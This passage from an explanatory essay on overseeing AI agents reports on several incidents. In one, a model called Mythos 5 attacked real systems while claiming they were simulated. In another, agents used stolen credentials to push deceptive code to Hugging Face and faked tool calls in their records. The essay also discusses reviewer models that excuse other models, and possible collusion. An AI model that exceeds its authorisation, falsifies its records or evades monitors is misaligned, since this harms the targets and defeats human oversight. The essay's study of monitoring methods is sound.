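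This shows that the model could recognise the evidence, but not that it deliberately ignored it. Unlike the original, the copies had not read the false statement that there was no internet access, and the researchers had asked them directly. Some of the gap between the copies and the original may therefore reflect misplaced trust in the instructions.

Next, the researchers paused the recorded session at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model settled on its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. But signs that the internet was real kept accumulating, so the evidence alone can't explain the decline.

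The answers also depended on who the researchers said would read them. Acknowledgements of harm rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not see. When the model admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

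Contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of one belief, so this method gave Anthropic good reason to doubt the model's account. But the method can't provide a better account, because small changes in wording affected the answers, and what a model says when asked may differ from what influenced it earlier.

Resampling with edited evidence tests a stated reason more directly. If Mythos 5 acted because it believed the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it act less often. The researchers ran the same kind of test on the two other models they studied closely. The unreleased research model had also called its surroundings simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

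| Model | Researchers' edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the systems were real, just before it committed to its plan | It acknowledged that they might be real in 88% of runs instead of 11%, but went ahead about 45% of the time either way |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the planned route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated one |
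| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real | It stopped within ten actions in 100% of runs instead of 5.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | It continued in 67% of runs instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner stating that access was not permitted | It continued in 23% of runs, mostly just reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator prohibiting access | It never continued |

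Mythos 5's stated belief explained at most part of its behavior. The model became far more willing to write that the systems might be real, but its actions did not clearly change. Only an unambiguous statement stopped the upload.

Opus 4.7's stated reason held up better. Evidence that it lacked permission made a large difference, while evidence that the company was real made almost none, as one would expect of a model that already knew this. But the model may not have thought carefully about permission. When the researchers asked who had granted it, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that its actions were not authorised.

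The research model's results show that written reasoning can affect what a model does next. The model stopped in 14% of runs after a neutral opening and in none after an opening that called the internet simulated. The results also undermined one of Anthropic's more hopeful conclusions from July. Anthropic had noted that this model, the newest of the three, stopped on its own once it recognised a real company. When researchers restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original trace accurately recorded that the model stopped, but a reader could not tell from it that stopping was unusual.

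Another experiment suggested that Mythos 5 was also influenced by its own momentum. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped it in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between. A reader would not have expected this from the written reasoning.

Each restart in these experiments began after some of the model's own questionable actions, which makes a repeat more likely. Another Claude model supplied the tools' replies in the longer runs, and language models classified most of the results. Comparisons between edited and unedited runs are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

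### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also examined the model's activations. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns them into a short written description. At 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning. For 44 of those actions, or 19%, the tool's descriptions indicated that something was real, although the model had written nothing like that nearby.

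A second tool measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a given word. It registered words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. Both results are consistent with doubts that the model did not write down.

These results are the weakest part of the evidence. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and the difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small. Some descriptions suggested that the model was building a justification for continuing, but it was writing an argument for continuing at the time, so the tool may only have described that text. Anthropic regards the results as inconclusive on their own. They would be much more useful if researchers had tested the tools on many cases where they already knew what the model was concealing.

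Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than the other methods because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But resampling is better for finding out what caused an action, because it works even if the model's own explanation is mistaken or dishonest, and it can prove that explanation wrong.

### The revised conclusion

Anthropic had attributed the incident mainly to an honest mistake, but by September it had concluded that Mythos 5 pursued its task recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which Anthropic called biased reasoning. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's words.

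Anthropic did not conclude that Mythos 5 had lied. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, tried to hide its actions, or had a goal beyond the task. The experiments show that the model's stated belief explains its behaviour poorly, but they do not establish what it believed. Anthropic's researchers also disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. Anthropic has published the transcript so that others can check the analysis, and has given METR access for an independent investigation.

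Mythos 5 got these tendencies from its training, which a trace doesn't record. Anthropic could not attribute them to any one cause. It had trained one version of the model with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible, and another without them. Employees found the second version more usable, and Anthropic released it. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises scored an average of 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the problem.

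It is also hard to say why newer models behave better. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a separate case in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. It reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree on whether newer models did better because of their training or because they recognised the test.

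### Recording reasons in a fixed format

Few operators could investigate a session as thoroughly as Anthropic did, and none could do it for 10,000 sessions a day. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose that agents instead record their reasons in the same fields at every step. For the kettle session, the fields might contain:

| Field | Entry before the refund |
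|---|---|
| Intent: why the agent took this step | Identify the faulty item |
| Observation: what it concluded from the result | The customer has bought a £35 kettle and a £240 coffee machine |
| Inference: how this affects what it does next | The coffee machine is faulty, so refund £240 |

The agent also records each version of its plan and what made it change the plan. At the end, it gives a verdict, a confidence score, the steps that support the verdict and the alternatives it rejected.

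Vispute and Kadam, who work on Oracle's cloud services, argue that an operator can't reliably work out afterwards why an agent acted as it did. They describe two runs of an agent that investigates database failures. In one, the agent checks a component because it is working through every layer in order. In the other, it checks the same component because of a word in an error message. The tool calls are identical, so only a record of the agent's intent could distinguish the runs. The agent's ordinary written reasoning might include that intent, but the wording would vary, making it hard to compare thousands of sessions.

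Vispute and Kadam accept the objection that a structured self-report is still a self-report, because the agent fills in the fields itself. It may invent a tidy reason after the fact, or write something that sounds sensible but means little. They argue against extracting reasons from ordinary text partly because a stated intent may be a rationalisation, but the same problem applies to a statement in a labelled field.

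They reply that operators can learn from consistent records even when individual entries are unreliable. Suppose the shop's agent reports 90% confidence in 200 refund decisions, but staff who review them agree with only 140, or 70%. The agent is overconfident, so the shop can send more of its decisions to a person. The shop doesn't have to know whether the agent was sincere about its confidence. The shop could also count how often the agent changes its plan, or find out which kinds of evidence tend to come before wrong decisions.

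Operators can check some entries against independent evidence. Vispute and Kadam's design logs tool requests, commands and file changes outside the agent's control, then compares them with the agent's record and calculates a score from 0 to 1. The comparison would reveal an agent that reported searching the Montreal region but searched Ashburn. It can also show whether an agent that planned to rule out a network fault ever ran a network test.

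Such a score covers only actions. If Mythos 5 had accurately recorded every command and given "publish a package in the simulated registry" as its intent, it would have scored perfectly. Vispute and Kadam had only planned their evaluation, so the design has no published results yet. If a company penalised agents for what they wrote in these fields, it could repeat Google's accident.

Comparing sessions could still expose some missing reasons, by the same logic as the experiments with hints. The shop could pick out every session in which a customer had two recent orders and complained about one. Suppose the agent refunded the wrong item far more often when that item came first in the list, but never mentioned the list's order in its intent or inference. The shop would then have found a likely influence that the agent's explanations left out, and could test it by resampling some of those sessions.

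## How much can human reviewers check?

Comparing sessions this way works only if somebody has read enough of them. Spending ten minutes on each of the refund agent's 10,000 daily sessions would take about 1,667 hours a day, or 208 eight-hour shifts. A shop wouldn't pay for that to supervise one agent, so its staff read a sample, or only the sessions an automatic check selects.

### How large a sample has to be

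Suppose a fault affects a share p of all sessions. A session chosen at random is free of the fault with probability 1 − p, and n such sessions are all free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one faulty session is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a small p, this reaches 95% when n is about 3/p.

| Frequency of the fault | Sessions needed for a 95% chance of including one | Eight-hour shifts at ten minutes a session |
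|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 62 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 624 |

The number of sessions in the last row equals the agent's entire output over three days. It is enough only if reviewers recognise the fault every time they see it. If they recognise it 70% of the time, they need to review about 43,000 sessions.

A team of five could read 240 sessions a day. If 10 of each day's 10,000 sessions are bad, the team has about a 21% chance of reading at least one of them in a day, and a 91% chance over ten days. Finding no bad sessions in a day's sample is therefore weak reassurance, because the fault rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 120 bad sessions a day.

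The team can find more bad sessions by choosing which ones to read. Suppose 500 sessions a day involve a customer with two recent orders, and these include eight of the day's ten bad sessions. Reading 240 of the 500 would turn up about four bad sessions a day, compared with one every four days if the 240 were drawn from the whole pool. But the team can't use the targeted sample to estimate the overall fault rate or learn about the other two bad sessions, so it also needs to read some sessions at random.

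Agents that are about equally accurate can need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation called READY, in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when they worked alone. Humans had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach a 76% reliability target. At the shop, that difference would add 960 sessions, or 20 shifts, of review every day.

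### How long people take, and how often they agree

Ten minutes per session is optimistic for anything more than a quick look. The annotators in *Counsel* (2026) took about 20 minutes per session on customer-service tasks like the shop's, even though a model had already marked the suspected errors. Coding sessions took 30 minutes. At 20 minutes per session, the shop's daily reading would take 417 shifts.

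Careful labelling takes longer still. For *TRAIL*, one person needed 30 to 40 minutes to label each trace, and four rounds of checking added 20 minutes each, for a total of nearly two hours. The 148 traces took more than 270 hours. In a sample of the traces, reviewers changed 5% to 6% of the spans. That suggests good agreement, though people who correct existing labels may agree more readily than people who label from scratch.

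People agree fairly well on whether a session succeeded. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), ten graduate students in AI used written criteria and screenshots to judge whether agents had completed tasks on a computer. When two students labelled the same session independently, they agreed 89% to 99% of the time, depending on the agent, with a kappa of 0.77 to 0.88. People agree less on where a session went wrong. Annotators of the long failures in LongRCA Bench chose the same faulty step only 40% of the time. A team can therefore trust its reviewers more to judge whether a session succeeded than to identify the step that made it fail.

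Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent's coding work, some of which contained defects that caused no visible error. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and sometimes they misread what they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they caught varied a lot between tasks. A reviewer of the kettle session could make the same mistake by confirming that the payment went through and that the purchase was less than 30 days old, without comparing the refund with the complaint.

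*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the usual long list of steps and summaries, people missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Faster checking is useful to a team with too much to read, but the added confidence could make the team's mistakes harder to correct.

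### Rare faults are easier to miss

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published the best-known experiment on searching for rare things. People looked for a target in cluttered images that somewhat resembled airport X-rays. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when only 1% did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" gradually spend less time searching before they give up.

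Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff offered a different explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They had 20 young adults look for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Only ten could press a key to correct their previous answer.

| Share of images with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
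| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the misses were slips by people who had seen the tool but had already pressed the key for "absent". Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity would matter much to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image rather than less than three.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested in a hospital whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read just these 100 cases, half of which had cancer, in a session of about three hours, they missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in daily work were found by all six.

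The two settings differed in more than rarity, because the six radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment. But people would probably try harder with patients they believed were real, so a lack of effort is unlikely to explain the higher miss rate.

The shop's bad sessions, at 0.1%, are rarer than the planted cancers, and any one kind of fault is rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Professionals may do better than people playing a game.

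None of these experiments used agent traces. A trace takes minutes to read, the reviewer can scroll back, and the fault is often a contradiction between two passages instead of an object to spot. Accidental key presses are therefore unlikely to matter much. Reviewers probably will still come to expect nothing and stop looking early, since radiologists did so even with no time limit. A team can't assume the 30% miss rate applies to its own reviewers, but if it tests them on a set in which half the sessions are bad, it should expect them to miss a larger share in their daily work, where bad sessions are rarer.

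### Long watches and trusted machines

Attention also declines over time. In 1948, Mackworth reported that people watching for brief, occasional signals detected fewer of them after the first half hour. In Mackworth's studies, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then.

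Researchers still disagree about what causes the decline. People may become worse at telling a signal from its background, become more reluctant to report one, or stop looking for a while. These results apply most directly to someone who watches a live dashboard, where a warning can disappear before they notice it. A reviewer who reads stored sessions sets their own pace, so the decline may be smaller.

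Reviewers who can see a machine's verdict may stop forming their own, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
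|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the researchers made up the AI suggestions instead of using a real product. A later study measured what happens when the AI overlooks something, which is the case that matters most for monitoring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye-tracking showed that readers also spent less time looking at the cancers the AI had missed.

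Reviewers who see a monitor model's score before they read a session may add little on the sessions where the model is wrong. The shop could hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. This would make reading slower, because the reviewer would no longer know where to look, so it suits a small audit better than the main queue.

### What users of Claude Code approve and interrupt

The largest body of evidence on how people supervise agents at work comes from Claude Code, a customer product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's models through its public API. New users let Claude Code run without approving any individual action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*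 reports that the experienced users had each run roughly 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that people switch from approving each action to stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but an interruption shows only that a user noticed one problem, and the data don't measure how many problems users missed.

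Most turns last about 45 seconds, so a user can follow them, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Through the programming interface, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. About 8,000 of the 998,481 calls sampled (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones.

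Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to run a command. An earlier figure from Anthropic was 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more critically than commands.

Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is broadly consistent with the research on attention. Auto mode, whose classifiers check each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

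The company published the study to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a prepared environment where they had no code of their own to lose, so real users might refuse more often. Willison, a programmer and blogger, pointed out that auto mode would also have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

The testers and the auto mode classifier missed many of the same dangerous commands. Auto mode allowed 116 of them, and the testers refused only six of those. Requiring a person's approval as well would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two kinds of mistake had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands may have been hard for both to recognise as dangerous.

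This is a reason for operators to ask people to review fewer things. A manager at the shop who approves five unusual refunds a day can read each complaint, but one who approves 500 will probably approve them without reading the complaints. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Letting a model read first

When there are too many sessions for people to read, a model can read them first and help people decide which to open. The main methods are search, summaries, clustering and ranked queues.

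A keyword search would not find the kettle session, because no word in it marks it as wrong. A reviewer can instead ask a question in plain language, such as "Did the agent refund an item the customer had not complained about?" A model applies the question to every session and returns the passages that seem to match, but someone has to think of the question first. Docent, a tool from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, works this way. It groups similar matches and cites the relevant part of each transcript so the reviewer can check the match.

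Summaries reduce a session to a few lines, which saves reviewers the most time on long coding sessions. But a summary can leave out the agent's mistake. For example, "The customer reported a faulty item and received a full refund" is an accurate summary of the kettle session, but it doesn't mention what the agent did wrong.

Clustering helps when nobody knows what to ask. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study how people use its models without having staff read their conversations. It works in four steps:

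1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details.
2. The program converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers, and groups those that are close together.
3. A model gives each group a title and a summary.
4. The program arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with broad topics and move to narrower ones.

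For its study of agents' autonomy, Anthropic similarly grouped related tool calls and calculated each group's average risk. Clustering can reveal an unexpected common pattern, such as hundreds of customers complaining about the same kettle. It is poor at finding a single bad session, because there are no similar sessions to group it with. Clio also drops very small groups to protect privacy, which removes some of the rarest behaviour.

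With a ranked queue, a model scores every session and people read from the top until they run out of time. The check from the earlier example, with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, would flag about 109 sessions, including nine of the shop's ten bad ones. People could read those 109 in 18 hours, compared with 1,667 hours for every session. They would miss the tenth bad session, which would be among the 9,891 the model had cleared.

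### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic used this approach on a large scale to look for cases where its models had broken into real systems during tests. The search covered the company's own evaluations and training runs, but not customers' sessions.

The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts. To disclose the results quickly, Anthropic relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. That search missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

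Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training environments, sub-agent logs, and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The table shows how long human review would have taken, assuming one minute per transcript and a working year of 2,000 hours.

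| Transcripts | Number | Time for people to read them |
|---|---|---|
| All those in the wider search | 481 million | About 4,000 working years |
| Those the scan flagged and Claude reviewed | 9.2 million | About 77 working years |

One minute would be far too short for many of them, since the runs in the known incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours.

The scan was a good way to narrow down the transcripts because an agent that reaches a real website usually leaves an address in the record, even if it writes that it is in a simulation. But the scan also excluded 98% of the transcripts from closer reading, including any in which an agent reached a real website but the address wasn't recorded. Claude's review may have had a different weakness. One of Anthropic's monitors had accepted Claude Mythos 5's claim that its surroundings were simulated, and a Claude model reading millions of transcripts could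 make the same mistake.

The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. That is encouraging, but four out of four is compatible with a recall as low as 40%, and the company knew about those incidents when it designed the search.

A random audit of the 472 million transcripts that the scan set aside could not establish whether they include a few bad ones. If people read 3,000 and found nothing, there could still be about 470,000 bad ones. To be 95% confident that fewer than 100 remained, they would have to read about 14 million, which would take 118 working years at a minute per transcript. Random samples are good for measuring common faults, but finding a handful of serious incidents in hundreds of millions of sessions requires knowing what traces such incidents leave.

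The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could run a search this large. It also notes that companies must legally report an incident only once they know about it, which means a company that searches less has less to report.

### How METR studied the Hugging Face attack

Outside investigators faced the same problem with less time. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes how two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied the agents that had attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal tests in July.

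OpenAI gave the reviewers more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had posted on the unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If each transcript were a million tokens long, one person would need more than 30 working years to read them all.

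The investigators therefore had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents, which often managed sub-agents, looked for patterns and picked out short passages for people to inspect. The work used about $400,000 of model calls, which OpenAI provided free. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check thoroughly in six days.

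Random sampling was useful for a narrower question, whether the transcripts covered most of the attack. METR picked 100 messages at random from the board, looked for the action that posted each one, and estimated that the agents in its transcripts had written well over 95% of the messages. Because many transcripts had small gaps, it estimated that it could see a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

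METR was open about the limits of its work:

- **Scope.** OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions. METR could not query the research model that ran about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI could redact confidential details.
- **False records.** About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked, so that the record showed one command while another ran. All those that METR found were small, obvious tests, but its classifiers missed at least one known case, and a more skilful fake would be harder to spot.
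- **Mistakes in the analysis.** One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- **Sympathetic readings.** GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

In one example of a sympathetic reading, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent did not clearly call this malicious and deceptive. METR had a second analysis agent look again, and that agent suggested that the earlier account might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

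METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It also thinks that nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI.

### Can AI reviewers be checked?

GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. A reader discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong objected that using GPT-5.6 Sol as the analyst would fail completely if models were cooperating against people. METR had raised the same possibility. It noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them.

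There is better evidence that reviewer models share a tendency to accept other models' accounts too easily than that they deliberately collude. GPT-5.6 Sol's charitable summaries and the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's account are both consistent with this tendency. It is a serious weakness because it makes persuasive misconduct the hardest kind to find. Collusion would be worse because the reviewer would look reliable on most sessions and fail on the ones that mattered.

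Operators can test reviewers, human or AI, with planted cases. Many airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes screeners see threats more often, gives them frequent feedback and measures their performance.

The shop could add 20 altered sessions to each day's records, each with a wrong refund, and count how many the model flags and how many of those reviewers then confirm. If 15 of the 20 were both flagged and confirmed, the estimated recall would be 75%, with a plausible range of about 51% to 91%. After 20 days at the same rate, the range would narrow to about 70% to 79%. In the hospital experiment, radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file an abnormal report. The shop could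 likewise reveal a planted session only when a reviewer tries to confirm the error, so that nobody contacts a customer about a refund that never happened.

Planted cases have limits. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding them gave no better recall than double screening, in which two people check every case. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including making them slow down and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and those also increased false alarms. Crudely planted cases may be too easy for AI reviewers, since Xu and Gao's classifier could find many planted errors from their wording alone. Real past incidents with the names changed make a fairer test, but a model that recognised the test could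 still behave well only while being tested.

Random audits of sessions that the model has cleared can reveal faults nobody thought to plant. Reading 100 cleared sessions a day would take the shop about 17 hours of staff time daily. Over a month, the reviewers would have a 95% chance of reading at least one session with a fault that affects one in 1,000. They should read the original trace without the model's summary, or they may repeat its mistake.

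Using a different company's model as a second reviewer reduces the risk that the reviewer favours a copy of itself. Some LessWrong readers asked why METR had not used Claude or a model with downloadable weights, and the investigation's report does not make clear whether METR could have. But different models can make the same errors, as the overlap between Llama and Claude in tests by Abbasi and colleagues suggested. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for labelling traces step by step, reports that two models gave the same label 91% of the time (kappa 0.82). Such high agreement shows that the labels are consistent, but it can't show that they are correct.

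The best way to catch a blind spot that models share is to check a record no model wrote, such as the payment company's ledger or a firewall log. An operator has good reason to use AI reviewers when nobody would otherwise read the sessions. But if it reports that "no problems were found," it should also say how many planted cases the reviewers caught and how many of the cleared sessions were read by people.

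### What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Like the Act's logging duties, this one starts in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. The measures must suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting in which people use it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

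- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

Under Article 26, the deployer must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

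The Act does not generally require a person to read every session or approve every decision, and it sets no sampling rate or minimum recall. For remote biometric identification, however, two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If a bank's agent assesses thousands of loan applications a day, how much its staff must review depends largely on what regulators accept as effective oversight.

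Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement. Mackworth's watchers did no better when he urged them to be attentive, and experienced radiologists still followed wrong suggestions more often than not. A bank could give its overseers fewer cases, regular breaks and feedback on planted errors. The share of planted errors they catch would also be much better evidence of effective oversight than a log showing that somebody clicked "approve" on every loan.
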